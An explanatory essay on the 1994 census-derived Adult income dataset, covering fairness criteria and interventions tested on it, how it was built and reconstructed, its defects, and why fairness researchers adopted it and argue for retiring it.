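# The Adult income dataset in algorithmic fairness research, and the case for retiring it

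## Fair classification and why researchers share test datasets

The Adult dataset contains 14 attributes for each of 48,842 people from a 1994 US census survey, and a label for whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Researchers use it to test methods for making automated decisions fairer, and Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) rank it among the three most popular datasets in their field. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) argued that the dataset's design limits what those tests can show, and offered newer census data as a replacement.

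### Classifiers, groups and base rates

A binary classifier is a rule that takes the recorded facts about a case and returns one of two answers, such as high income or low. In tabular data, each row is a person and each column is an attribute. To build the rule, a developer collects rows that already contain the true answer (the label) and runs a training algorithm that looks for patterns linking the other columns to it. For a new person, most classifiers compute a score, roughly an estimate of the chance that the label is positive, and predict positive if the score exceeds a threshold. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas and colleagues, explains that a threshold of 1/2 on the true probability produces the fewest errors when both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

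Accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, doesn't show who is affected by the errors, so researchers also compare true and false positive rates across groups. The true positive rate is the share of people with a positive label who get a positive prediction, and the false positive rate is the share of people with a negative label who get one.

Fairness research compares such rates across groups defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race or age on which the law restricts discrimination. Each group has a base rate, the share of its members whose true label is positive. Base rates usually differ between groups, and this difference causes many of the problems described below.

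Deleting the protected column does not help much. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and reject it because other columns carry the same information. Ten attributes that each correlate slightly with sex can together predict it well, and a training algorithm will use them if doing so improves accuracy.

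### Three criteria and a worked example

Write Y for the true label, Ŷ for the prediction, and A for the protected attribute, with a and b as two groups. Demographic parity is the requirement that positive predictions come at the same rate in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, looks only at people whose true label is positive and requires the same true positive rate in every group:

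P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

Equalized odds, from the same paper, adds the matching condition for people whose true label is negative, so that the false positive rates agree as well:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

Suppose there are two groups, a and b, of 100 invented people each. Group a has 40 high earners and group b has 20. A classifier first applies the same threshold to everyone, and then someone lowers it for group b only.

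| Group and threshold | High earners predicted positive | Others predicted positive | All positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a, common threshold | 30 of 40 (75%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 36 of 100 |
| Group b, common threshold | 15 of 20 (75%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 23 of 100 |
| Group b, lowered threshold | 18 of 20 (90%) | 18 of 80 (22.5%) | 36 of 100 |

Under the common threshold, equalized odds holds exactly, and therefore so does equal opportunity, but demographic parity fails by 13 percentage points. Lowering the threshold for group b closes that gap, but it violates the other two criteria and raises the total number of errors from 29 to 36.

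The clash is a matter of arithmetic. A group's rate of positive predictions equals

true positive rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

If two groups have the same true and false positive rates, the difference between their selection rates is (true positive rate − false positive rate) × (difference in base rates). Here that is 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.13, the 13-point gap in the table. The gap disappears only when the base rates are equal, or when the true and false positive rates are equal and the predictions therefore carry no information about the label. *Classification* proves the general result. Equal opportunity alone is less restrictive. A classifier that picked 15 high earners and 21 others from group b would satisfy both equal opportunity and demographic parity, but its false positive rate would be 26% in group b and 10% in group a.

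Researchers therefore have to choose between demographic parity and equalized odds, and the choice is contested. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity for two reasons. A lender could choose carefully in one group and carelessly in another and still satisfy it, provided the same percentage of each group is accepted. And a perfect predictor fails whenever base rates differ; in the example, it would pick 40 people from group a and 20 from group b. Equalized odds avoids both problems by treating the label as correct, but if the label records an existing injustice, equal error rates do nothing to correct it. This worry seems hard to dismiss when the label is income, since unequal pay may be part of what a fairness researcher objects to.

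All three criteria depend only on the joint statistics of label, group and prediction. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" and show their limitation by constructing two situations with identical statistics. In one, the most accurate score uses group membership directly. In the other, it uses only a relevant feature, such as wealth, that happens to differ between groups. No oblivious test can distinguish the two. The criteria are convenient, though, because anyone can compute them on any table with a label column and a group column, without knowing much about the people in it.

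### Where a method can intervene

A fairness intervention changes the data, the training or the decisions of a classifier to reduce a measured disparity. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, surveyed 341 publications and found 123 that change the data before training (pre-processing), 212 that change the training (in-processing) and 56 that adjust a finished classifier (post-processing). Some publications belong to more than one category.

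Learning fair representations, or LFR, acts before training. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, replace each person's record with a list of probabilities, one for each of K prototypes. A prototype is an artificial person, a point in the same space as the real records, and the nearer a real person lies to it, the higher the probability. An optimizer then moves the prototypes around to minimize a weighted sum of three losses:

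L = A_z · L_z + A_x · L_x + A_y · L_y

L_z compares the protected group with everybody else: for each prototype it takes the difference between the two groups' average probabilities, and it adds up the sizes of those differences. L_x measures how badly the prototypes reconstruct the original records, and L_y how badly they predict the label. The weights A_z, A_x and A_y set how much of one goal to give up for another. LFR's own prediction is a weighted sum of the prototype probabilities, so if L_z reaches zero, the average prediction is the same in both groups. (Equal averages do not guarantee equal shares above a threshold, so parity in the final yes-or-no decisions still needs checking.)

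Zemel and colleagues intended an impartial party to build the cleaned representation and a vendor to train a classifier on it. On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, the largest difference between men and women on any prototype was 0.0027. When they reused the representation to predict age instead of income, accuracy was less than 7% lower than with the raw records, and the disparity between men and women was more than 97% lower.

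The reductions approach acts during training. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, start from a constrained problem: find the classifier with the lowest error whose disparity stays within a set tolerance. They attach a price, λ, to each fairness constraint and look for the balance point of

error + λ × (disparity − tolerance)

The search alternates between raising the penalties for whichever constraints the current classifiers violate and retraining an ordinary classifier with the new penalties. These penalties are applied to individual examples. In the worked example under demographic parity, group a gets too many positive predictions. The next round might therefore add a penalty of 0.1 to every positive prediction in group a and subtract 0.1 in group b, on top of the usual penalty of 1 for a mistake. This makes borderline people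 in group a more likely to get a negative prediction and those in group b more likely to get a positive one. The final model keeps the classifiers from every round and picks one at random for each prediction.

The underlying training algorithm does not need to be designed for fairness, and the developer needs the protected attribute only during training. A developer who wants to avoid randomized decisions can try a grid of penalty weights for unfairness and keep a single classifier. This works with two groups, but when Agarwal and colleagues split Adult into four groups by sex and race, the grid would have needed three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which they judged would take too much computation.

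Agarwal and colleagues measure each group against the overall average. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on such methods, points out that two groups can therefore differ from each other by up to twice the tolerance. The method's guarantee for new data is also weaker for smaller groups, because the error term typically falls as one over the square root of the number of people in the group. For equalized odds, only the people in the group with a given label count, so a group with few positive labels gets a loose guarantee however large the dataset is. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments on four datasets, including Adult, the reductions generally matched or beat the older methods, and almost every method removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy.

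Hardt and colleagues adjust predictions after training by choosing separate score thresholds for each group. For equal opportunity, one fixed threshold per group is enough, and they choose the thresholds that equalize true positive rates with the lowest loss. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, and the only fixed thresholds that match both rates may be useless ones that accept everybody or nobody. They therefore allow a group to have two thresholds, with a negative prediction below the lower one, a positive prediction above the upper one, and a weighted coin flip in between. The resulting classifier can perform no better than the score does in the group where it works worst.

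This adjustment takes little computation and works even when nobody can inspect the classifier's internals. However, it requires knowing each person's group at the moment of decision, and it openly holds different groups to different standards, which many people find objectionable. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is the best possible one, adjusting it this way yields the best classifier that satisfies equalized odds. *Classification* reports the conventional wisdom that gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard technique, often come close to the best possible score on tables with many more rows than columns. Adult is such a table, so more elaborate interventions may have little room to do better on it, and comparisons between them could depend on small differences.

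### What a benchmark is for

Researchers cannot tell from theory which intervention will do best on a particular bank's records, so they compare methods by experiment. A benchmark is a shared dataset and task for these comparisons. Hardt (2025) describes the procedure in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Researchers split the data into a training set and a test set, use the training set however they like, and rank the models on the test set.

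*Datasets*, another chapter of the textbook by Barocas and colleagues, describes the benefits of sharing test datasets. Testing a method on real data shows that its inventor did not make up inputs to suit it. Using a well-known dataset also helps prevent suspicion that the inventor searched for one that made the method look good. Practitioners can rely partly on published rankings to choose a method, hoping that the one that performs best on the benchmark will also perform best on their own data.

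That hope is a claim about external validity, the extent to which a result found on one dataset holds for other data and settings. In the best-known test of external validity, which comes from image recognition, Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two famous benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran many existing models on them. Every model did worse on the new test sets, by an amount equal to about five years of progress in the field, but the models that had done well on the old test sets also tended to do well on the new ones. *Datasets* concludes that a model's accuracy on one dataset is little guide to its accuracy on others, but that the relative performance of models can carry over.

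The image experiment gives only weak grounds for expecting fairness results to behave the same way. Recht and colleagues ranked models on accuracy alone and changed the data as little as possible. A fairness comparison involves both accuracy and a disparity, and the disparity depends on base rates, which can differ greatly between populations. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues more generally that benchmark scores can support scientific conclusions if researchers attend to construct validity, meaning whether the task measures what they think it measures.

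When researchers share a dataset, a flaw in it affects every comparison they run on it rather than a single paper, and more papers do not average the flaw out. If a quirk of the label lets classifiers reach demographic parity with unusually little loss of accuracy, every intervention tested on that dataset will appear to sacrifice little accuracy. Twenty papers that report this will seem to replicate one another, even though they all used the same rows. The flaw can also affect future methods, because researchers keep the design choices that scored well and drop the rest. Ding and colleagues argue that the $50,000 cut-off in Adult's label is roughly this kind of quirk.

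## How the dataset was made from a 1994 census survey

### The March 1994 interviews

Adult comes from the 1994 Current Population Survey, not the full census, which takes place once a decade. The US Census Bureau conducts the survey every month for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, mainly to measure employment among people in the households it samples. In many months the Census Bureau adds a supplement, an extra set of questions on a topic such as fertility, food security or voting, according to its *Current Population Survey, March 1994 (Annual Demographic) Technical Documentation*. The March supplement asks about income and work over the previous year. It is now called the Annual Social and Economic Supplement (CPS ASEC), but in 1994 the Census Bureau published the results as the Annual Demographic File.

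According to the file's catalogue entry, the US Census Bureau's *Current Population Survey* (1995), the Bureau contacted about 57,000 housing units for personal interviews and added 2,500 Hispanic households to the March sample. The sample included areas in every state and the District of Columbia. The survey covered only civilians living outside institutions and members of the armed forces living in households, so it left out prisoners and soldiers in barracks.

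The best thing about Adult is probably its origin in this survey. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) compiled a datasheet for Adult in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, answering more than fifty standard questions about the dataset's purpose, contents and collection. They credit the Census Bureau with a sample designed to represent the US population, interviewers who were trained and paid, respondents who consented, and good documentation of the original variables. Ding and colleagues similarly contrast the Bureau's methods with those behind some well-known machine learning datasets, whose makers collected data haphazardly or without the subjects' consent.

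Adult combines answers about two different periods, a detail rarely included in descriptions of the dataset. The answers on income and employment refer to 1993, the year before the interview, while those on age, marital status and household refer to March 1994. Someone who divorced in January 1994 is therefore recorded as divorced, but with income from a year when they were married.

### Becker's filters and the label

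The survey file contained 287,984 records, a mixture of households, families and individuals, with about 340 variables for each individual. Barry Becker, who worked in the data mining group of the computer company Silicon Graphics, reduced it to one table of people. The filter he used appears on the dataset's page, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996):

`((AAGE>16) && (AGI>100) && (AFNLWGT>1) && (HRSWK>0))`

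The dataset includes only people with an age above 16, an adjusted gross income above $100, a survey weight above 1, and weekly working hours above zero. The stated aim was to get "reasonably clean records".

The original sample was designed to represent the country, but after the filtering, which Fabris and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary, Adult at best represents people who work. Despite its name, it includes 17-year-olds, and it leaves out adults who did no paid work, such as many retired people and full-time parents. This exclusion matters for fairness research because men and women, or people of different races, may differ in whether they have paid work at all. Adult can't show that difference because Becker removed the people without work.

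The donors then replaced each person's dollar income with one of two labels, >50K or <=50K. According to the older notes on the dataset, preserved in the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*, 23.93% of the rows are labeled >50K.

It is less clear whose income the label describes. Kohavi later helped make a larger dataset from the same survey, *Census-Income (KDD)*. According to its page in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the two datasets' labels may behave differently because the larger one uses total personal income and Adult uses adjusted gross income. Adjusted gross income is a taxpayer's income after certain deductions, and a married couple who file a joint tax return have one figure between them. If the survey file assigned a couple's joint figure to only one spouse, some of the income gap between men and women in Adult would be an accounting artifact. The UCI notes do not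 explain how the Bureau handled such couples, so papers that describe the label as what a person earns are assuming that it reflects each spouse's own income.

### Kohavi's 1996 paper

Ronny Kohavi, Becker's colleague at Silicon Graphics and the dataset's other donor, used Adult to study how classifiers improve with more data. Most earlier studies of the naive Bayes classifier had used small databases. In *Scaling Up the Accuracy of Naive-Bayes Classifiers* (1996), Kohavi asked whether their good results would hold on larger ones.

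Naive Bayes treats each attribute as separate evidence about the label, assuming that attributes are independent among people with the same label. This makes it fast, but the assumption fails badly on a table like Adult. Being recorded as married and being recorded as a husband are nearly the same fact, yet naive Bayes counts both. A decision tree avoids this double counting by splitting the rows on one attribute at a time, so that each split depends on the earlier ones. However, after a couple of dozen levels of splits, very few rows remain on which to base a decision.

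Kohavi plotted the accuracy of naive Bayes and C4.5, a standard decision-tree program, as the number of training rows grew. C4.5 was more accurate on Adult. He then proposed a hybrid, NBTree, which splits the data like a decision tree but puts a naive Bayes classifier at the end of each branch. Before each split, the algorithm uses held-out rows to estimate how much the error would fall if each resulting part had its own naive Bayes classifier instead of sharing one. It splits only if the relative reduction is large enough and the branch still has enough rows. NBTree was more accurate than both C4.5 and naive Bayes on the three largest datasets in the paper, including Adult.

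Kohavi was interested in Adult for its size. He introduced the dataset in a one-sentence footnote that gives education and hours of work as example attributes, and his paper does not discuss discrimination. The older UCI notes recommend the dataset for similar reasons: "Hard domain with a nice number of records."

Those notes also list the error rates of 16 algorithms, and five of the results give an idea of the range:

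| Method | Error on Adult |
|---|---|
| Always predicting low income | 24.78% |
| Nearest neighbor (copying the label of the most similar person) | 21.42% |
| Naive Bayes | 16.12% |
| C4.5 | 15.54% |
| NBTree | 14.10% |
| Naive Bayes with selected attributes | 14.05% |

(The first row follows from the class shares after rows with missing values are removed.) Twenty-five years later, the gradient-boosted trees that Ding and colleagues trained on their reconstruction of Adult had an error of 13.6%. The rows differ slightly, so the comparison is rough, but the error seems to have fallen by about half a percentage point in that time. Classifiers had apparently come close to the limit of what these columns can predict before fairness researchers began using the dataset.

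Becker and Kohavi gave the data to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection at the University of California, Irvine. The current page lists the donation date as 30 April 1996, while the older notes record that the repository received the data on 19 May. The donors had already split the rows at random with MLC++, a software library that Kohavi helped write. They put two thirds, or 32,561 people, in a training file and the other 16,281 in a test file, for a total of 48,842. The repository still distributes Adult as two files.

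### The columns

The table below lists the 14 attributes and the label. The right-hand column shows an invented person's entries in the file's format.

| Column | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| age | Age in years | 42 |
| workclass | Type of employment, such as private, state government or self-employed | Private |
| fnlwgt | Survey weight | 180000 |
| education | Level of education, in 16 categories | Bachelors |
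| education-num | The same level as a number | 13 |
| marital-status | Seven categories | Married-civ-spouse |
| occupation | 14 broad groups | Sales |
| relationship | Position in the household, in six categories | Wife |
| race | Five categories | Black |
| sex | Female or Male | Female |
| capital-gain | Profit from selling assets, in dollars | 0 |
| capital-loss | Loss from selling assets, in dollars | 0 |
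| hours-per-week | Weekly working hours | 40 |
| native-country | Country of birth, in 41 categories | United-States |
| income | The label | <=50K |

Two of the 14 attributes add no information about the person, because education-num repeats education and fnlwgt concerns the sampling. Other attributes overlap. For example, the relationship column includes the values Husband and Wife, which show the sex of many married people.

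The country names show that the file was roughly prepared. They include the misspellings "Columbia", "Trinadad&Tobago" and "Holand-Netherlands", and South Korea and Hong Kong are cut to "South" and "Hong".

### Defects in the data

Fnlwgt stands for "final weight". No sample matches the population exactly, so the Census Bureau gives each respondent a weight, with larger weights for respondents who represent more people. The Bureau adjusts the weights until the weighted totals agree with three sets of independent population estimates: one by state, one by Hispanic origin, age and sex, and one by race, age and sex. Correcting for one set disturbs the others, so the Bureau repeats the whole cycle six times.

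A classifier that takes fnlwgt as an input treats it as if it were a trait like age. People with similar demographic characteristics should have similar weights, but only within the same state, because each state's sample has its own probability of selection. Adult has no state column, so nobody can make that comparison. Kohavi seems to have recognized the problem later. The larger census dataset comes with an instruction to leave the weight out of classifiers and use it in any real analysis of the population.

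Ignoring the weight altogether also causes a problem. The Bureau added Hispanic households to the March sample, and the weights correct for this. When researchers count every row equally, as they do when they compute an ordinary accuracy or selection rate, their figures describe the rows in the file rather than American workers.

About 7% of the rows have missing values, which occur only in the workclass, occupation and native-country columns. Dropping these rows reduces the dataset from 48,842 people to 45,222, with 30,162 in the training file and 15,060 in the test file. YData's *census report*, a profile of the training file, counts 4,262 empty cells. These are in 2,399 rows, so an incomplete row typically lacks more than one answer.

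The people with incomplete rows were also less likely to be high earners than the rest. Only about 13% of the 3,620 were high earners, so dropping them raises the share of high earners in the dataset from 23.93% to 24.78%. Kohavi removed them in 1996 to keep the treatment of unknown values from affecting the comparison between algorithms, but not all later researchers have done the same.

The Census Bureau caps reported capital gains at $99,999, a practice called top-coding, so that nobody can identify a respondent from an unusually large profit. A person who made $100,000 from selling shares therefore looks the same as one who made $5 million. This loses little for the prediction task, because either amount would normally put a person well above the $50,000 line. The column is a problem, however, if the label measures adjusted gross income, because capital gains are part of that income and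 the model would be given part of what it is meant to predict.

Errors in reported income are harder to assess. Respondents stated their own incomes, and Fabris and colleagues note that the Census Bureau has long worried about under-reporting. Someone with an income of $53,000 who reports $48,000 gets the wrong label, whereas the same understatement at $30,000 or $90,000 doesn't change the label. The number of wrong labels therefore depends on how many people are near the cut-off. The error rate could also differ by group, though Adult contains no data to check this. If men under-reported more than women, the true difference in base rates would be larger than the one in the file.

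The race column has five values: White, Black, Asian-Pac-Islander, Amer-Indian-Eskimo and Other. Fabris and colleagues single out the combined Asian and Pacific Islander category as outdated. The American Community Survey now codes the two groups separately and has another code for people of two or more races. I think fairness research loses more from the treatment of Hispanic respondents.

The survey recorded Hispanic origin for every person, and the Bureau enlarged its March sample to cover Hispanic households better, but Becker's extract leaves out Hispanic origin. Researchers using Adult can therefore measure how a classifier treats Hispanic people only through crude stand-ins, such as birth in Mexico or Cuba.

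### Rebuilding Adult from the survey

For 25 years the dataset's documentation gave its source only as the "1994 Census database". The Census Bureau publishes several data products, so this did not identify which file the data came from. Ding and colleagues wanted the original incomes in dollars, so they had to find the same people in the Bureau's records.

The researchers reconstructing Adult got their first clue from the larger census dataset, whose documentation names the Current Population Survey. Kohavi had helped create both datasets, so they tried the survey's 1994 supplement. Becker and Kohavi also answered their questions about Adult's origin. The researchers obtained the survey data through IPUMS, a service that distributes census and survey records to researchers, and named their reconstruction IPUMS Adult.

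They then had to work out which survey variable lay behind each of Adult's 15 columns, counting the label. Adult's documentation does not link its columns to named survey variables, and IPUMS offered more than 400 candidates for that year. Ding and colleagues handled one column at a time:

1. They searched IPUMS by keyword for variables that might correspond to the column.
2. For each candidate, they read the survey documentation and wrote a translation from the survey's codes to Adult's categories.
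3. They added the translated candidate to the columns they had already matched, and looked for the nearest neighbor of every Adult row, meaning the survey respondent whose values were most similar.
4. They accepted the candidate only if every row in Adult had an exact match, on the new column and on all the earlier ones together.

Suppose Ding and colleagues had already matched age and sex and were testing a variable for working hours. A 42-year-old woman in Adult who worked 40 hours would need a counterpart in the survey with the same age, sex and hours. With only three columns, a wrong variable might pass, because many respondents share those values. The test becomes much stricter as columns are added, since a single respondent has to match on all of them. By the end, 13 of the 15 columns matched exactly for all 48,842 rows, which would be hard to explain if they had picked the wrong survey.

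The two exceptions were native-country and fnlwgt. For native-country, the vast majority of rows matched, but the rest matched only after Ding and colleagues changed the codes for Russia and Guyana to "unknown". Neither country is among Adult's 41 values, and Ding and colleagues could not find out why. Some of the column's missing values apparently belong to people born in Russia or Guyana who did give their country of birth, which was lost when someone prepared the file. Fabris and colleagues instead attribute Adult's missing values to recording problems or to respondents who could not remember.

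Ding and colleagues compared the fnlwgt column with every weight variable in IPUMS. The closest had a similar distribution, but none matched exactly, and they left the column out of their experiments. As a result, they could not apply Becker's condition that the weight exceed 1. With the other filters applied, their reconstruction, IPUMS Adult, has 49,531 rows, 689 more than Adult. They think the missing condition is the likely reason for the difference.

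Their own experiments seem to use fewer people than that. They report 32,094 in the training set and 13,755 in the test set, or 45,849 in total. That is 7.4% fewer rows, the same share that Adult loses when researchers drop incomplete rows, so they probably dropped them too.

IPUMS Adult draws on the same interviews, so it has the same under-reported incomes, capped capital gains and old race categories. But it keeps income in dollars, which let Ding and colleagues move the cut-off away from $50,000 and measure how much the fairness results changed.

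## Why fairness researchers settled on Adult

### From German Credit to Adult

Adult had been public for 13 years before a fairness paper used it, as far as Ding and colleagues could find. By then, research on discrimination in machine learning had begun on another UCI dataset, German Credit, which holds 1,000 loan records from a bank in southern Germany. *Discrimination-aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) used German Credit to test a method for finding discriminatory classification rules. A classification rule is an if-then pattern that a program extracts from past cases, such as "if an applicant is from this district, the applicant is a bad risk".

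Pedreschi and colleagues showed that deleting the protected columns does not make such rules safe if other background knowledge is available. For example, if most people in a district belong to one ethnic minority, according to census figures, then a rule about the district works as a rule about the minority, a practice known as redlining. They proved a result that uses background knowledge to link apparently harmless rules to discriminatory ones.

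The same three researchers used German Credit again in *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (2009) and, with a second financial dataset, in *Data mining for discrimination discovery* (2010). Many others followed them, so Adult was not the obvious default at the start. *Lecture 3*, slides from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, likens German Credit to Zachary's karate club, the tiny friendship network that network researchers use as a stock example.

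*Building classifiers with independency constraints* (Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy, 2009) is the earliest fairness paper on Adult that Ding and colleagues know of. To prevent discrimination, it proposes and tests two ways to build an accurate classifier whose predictions are independent of a given attribute, even though the labels in the training data wrongly depend on it. When that attribute is sex, this independence is demographic parity between men and women. Ding and colleagues write that the sensitive attributes in Adult contributed to the choice of dataset.

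Nobody decides a person's income by predicting it, so researchers needed a scenario that connected the income label to discrimination. *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models*, a later overview by Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy of their own work, describes a bank that wants to know whether a potential client has a high income, using a model that is neutral between men and women.

The story fits some methods badly. In 2009 Kamiran and Calders also published a technique that "massages" the training labels. A naive Bayes classifier ranks people by how likely they are to have a positive label. The method then changes negative labels to positive in the protected group, starting with the highest-ranked people, until both groups have the same share of positives. This arguably corrects the record if the label is a loan officer's biased decision, but Adult's labels record income, so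 the method can mark a woman who earned $45,000 as having earned more than $50,000.

Zemel and colleagues ran the massaging method on Adult in 2013, as one of the rivals to LFR, their own method for cleaning data before training. They compared LFR with four variants of massaging, with logistic regression that carries a penalty for unfairness, and with plain logistic regression. They used three datasets, which they already called "standard":

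| Dataset | People | Protected attribute | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | Age | Good or bad credit |
| Adult | 45,222 | Sex | Income above $50,000 |
| Heritage Health | 147,473 | Age, split at 65 | Any days in hospital that year |

Zemel and colleagues took their protected attributes from earlier papers. They used age for German Credit because Kamiran and Calders had, and for sex in Adult they cited a 2011 fairness paper and Kohavi. Kohavi's paper has nothing to do with discrimination, so it can only support the choice of dataset.

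LFR reached very low disparities on all three datasets while keeping fairly high accuracy. Massaging performed quite well on Adult but considerably worse on Heritage Health. The paper that did much to popularize Adult therefore also showed the risk of relying on it alone, since a researcher who had tested massaging only on Adult would have overrated the method. Adult became a default while Heritage Health did not, likely in part because Heritage Health took more effort to use. Its data came from a prize competition, and Zemel and colleagues described each patient with the 1,157 features that the winning team had used.

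### What the file offered

Fabris and colleagues find the same basic merits in Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, a criminal justice dataset. All three come from human processes, contain protected attributes, and have base rates that differ between groups.

In Adult, men are much more likely than women to have incomes above $50,000. Ding and colleagues report that this threshold falls at about the 89th percentile for women, so roughly 11% of women are above it. Women make up a third of the rows, and 24% of all rows are above the threshold, which puts the share among men at about 30%. An accurate classifier will therefore predict high incomes for men much more often than for women, and a new method can visibly shrink that gap.

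Dataset size matters because a disparity is a difference between two estimated rates, and small samples make those estimates imprecise. If a German Credit test set has 300 people, 100 of them in the smaller group, and a classifier selects 30% of that group, the selection rate has a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Two interventions that differ by 3 points are then hard to tell apart. Adult's test file contains about 5,400 women, so the margin for the same rate is about 1.2 points.

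Adult's binary label suited the early fairness criteria, which need one outcome to count as favorable. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (Xiao, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists "high income" with "good credit" and "no recidivism" as examples of favorable labels. German Credit also has a binary label with a favorable outcome, and its label is closer to a real decision.

Adult was also easy to start using. Anyone could download it free, already split into training and test files, and compare a first classifier's error rate with those in the old UCI notes. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) attributes Adult's popularity to its size and its plain tabular format, which lets researchers apply their usual steps for cleaning and encoding data.

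### Toolkits, baselines and habit

None of these properties is unique to Adult. Together they better explain why it was a reasonable choice in 2009 than why researchers kept using it. Fabris and colleagues think early papers by Pedreschi, Calders and their colleagues, along with an influential news article about COMPAS, probably gave the three datasets their status. Once the datasets were famous, researchers had clear incentives to try new ideas on them, which established them further.

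One incentive to use Adult is that it makes methods easier to compare. A researcher with a new intervention has to show that it beats the old ones, and Adult already has published results to check against and working code to run. On an unfamiliar dataset, the researcher has to clean the data, choose the groups and retune every older method, and a reviewer may still suspect that the older methods got less care. For example, Ding and colleagues describe LFR as a standard baseline, so later authors had a reason to run it. To check that it worked, they would naturally use a dataset on which its inventors had reported results, such as Adult.

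Software packages then made the habit of using Adult easier to follow. AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), a toolkit from IBM, combines datasets, interventions and fairness measures. Its demonstration notebook for LFR loads Adult with a ready-made component and applies the method to it, so a newcomer can run a complete fairness experiment without making any decisions about data. Fairlearn, another open-source package, also includes Adult among its few standard examples.

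Recent papers show the influence of these packages. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses AIF360's versions of Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and a bank marketing dataset, and cites reproducibility as the reason. A footnote in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) cites Fairlearn's website as the source of Adult. In *FairRF* (2026), d'Alosio, Hort and colleagues compared their method with 26 baselines, including earlier interventions. They took the code for several of those interventions, and for one of their fairness measures, from AIF360.

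The toolkit also suits problems like Adult's. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) benchmarks interventions on privacy-protected artificial data using AIF360, which natively supports binary labels and binary protected attributes for all its interventions. The benchmark therefore reduces each protected attribute to two groups. A dataset with five ethnic groups and a graded outcome would need either new code or the same reduction.

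Fabris and colleagues suggest that by using these datasets, researchers signal that they know which data the field normally uses and that they did not invent a dataset to suit their method. Reviewers have some reason to value both. But researchers can send both signals with a dataset that has little to do with the problem their method is supposed to solve, and Fabris and colleagues advise skepticism toward broad claims of real-world importance that rest on these datasets.

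### COMPAS and German Credit

The COMPAS dataset became a default through journalism. The investigative news organization ProPublica assembled it to audit the COMPAS tool, which estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The records cover defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the tool scored in 2013 and 2014. Among defendants who did not reoffend, ProPublica found, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have a higher-risk score. The company behind the tool answered that its scores predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. As Grazioso and colleagues explain, both claims can be true when base rates differ. Researchers who used COMPAS were therefore working with data from a public dispute, whereas Adult has never been the subject of one.

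The main flaw in COMPAS is that its label records whether the police arrested someone again, not whether the person committed another offense. If the police watch some neighborhoods more closely than others, the label will be wrong more often for some groups. A classifier with equal true positive rates across groups on this data may be fair only for predicting arrests.

German Credit has a worse problem for anyone studying sex discrimination. A single column combines sex with marital status. One of its codes covers single men as well as women who are married, separated or divorced, so researchers can't determine every applicant's sex. The original documentation wrongly implied that each code belonged to one sex. The statistician Ulrike Grömping published a correction in 2019, but AIF360's source code derives a sex column from these codes. In 2026, d'Alosio and colleagues still use sex as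 a protected attribute in German Credit.

Zemel and colleagues' experiment shows that age is a usable alternative in that dataset. But the dataset contains only people who received a loan between 1973 and 1975, so it has no information about anyone the bank turned away.

Researchers have used Adult more than COMPAS or German Credit, even though Fabris and colleagues rate its prediction task as contrived and those in the other two as realistic. Convenience may have mattered more than realism. Adult records sex in its own column, is far larger than German Credit, and needs less cleaning than COMPAS. Fabris and colleagues put the share of missing values at 7% in Adult and 80% in COMPAS.

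### The reasons authors give now

Authors writing in 2025 and 2026 often justify using Adult by its popularity with other researchers. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* calls Adult and COMPAS "canonical", *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* calls its four datasets "well-studied", and d'Alosio and colleagues call theirs "widely adopted in the fairness literature". *Where to Intervene?* uses both Adult and ACSIncome, the census task that Ding and colleagues designed to replace it, and justifies both by calling them "widely used in fairness research".

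*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), a comparison of methods for reducing bias, justifies using Adult, COMPAS and a credit dataset on the grounds that they are well-established benchmarks, cover the three most studied protected attributes, and contain real data from "fairness-critical decision domains". The description of its domain is doubtful for Adult, because predicting people's income is not a decision about them in the way that granting a loan is.

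*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) gives no reason for using Adult or COMPAS in its dataset section. The method is meant for data with many columns, and only the third dataset, which has 279 attributes for 452 heart-rhythm patients, clearly fits. The entry for that dataset does give a reason, which is that the data requires variable selection. Researchers apparently need to explain the choice of an unusual dataset, but not of a default such as Adult or COMPAS.

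Some authors have a technical reason for using Adult. d'Alosio and colleagues test whether their method protects people defined by two attributes at once, such as Black women. For that experiment they keep only Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, because each has two protected attributes, though one of German Credit's is its unreliable sex column. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* splits the data by race, age and sex at once to study very small groups, so it needs a dataset that records all three.

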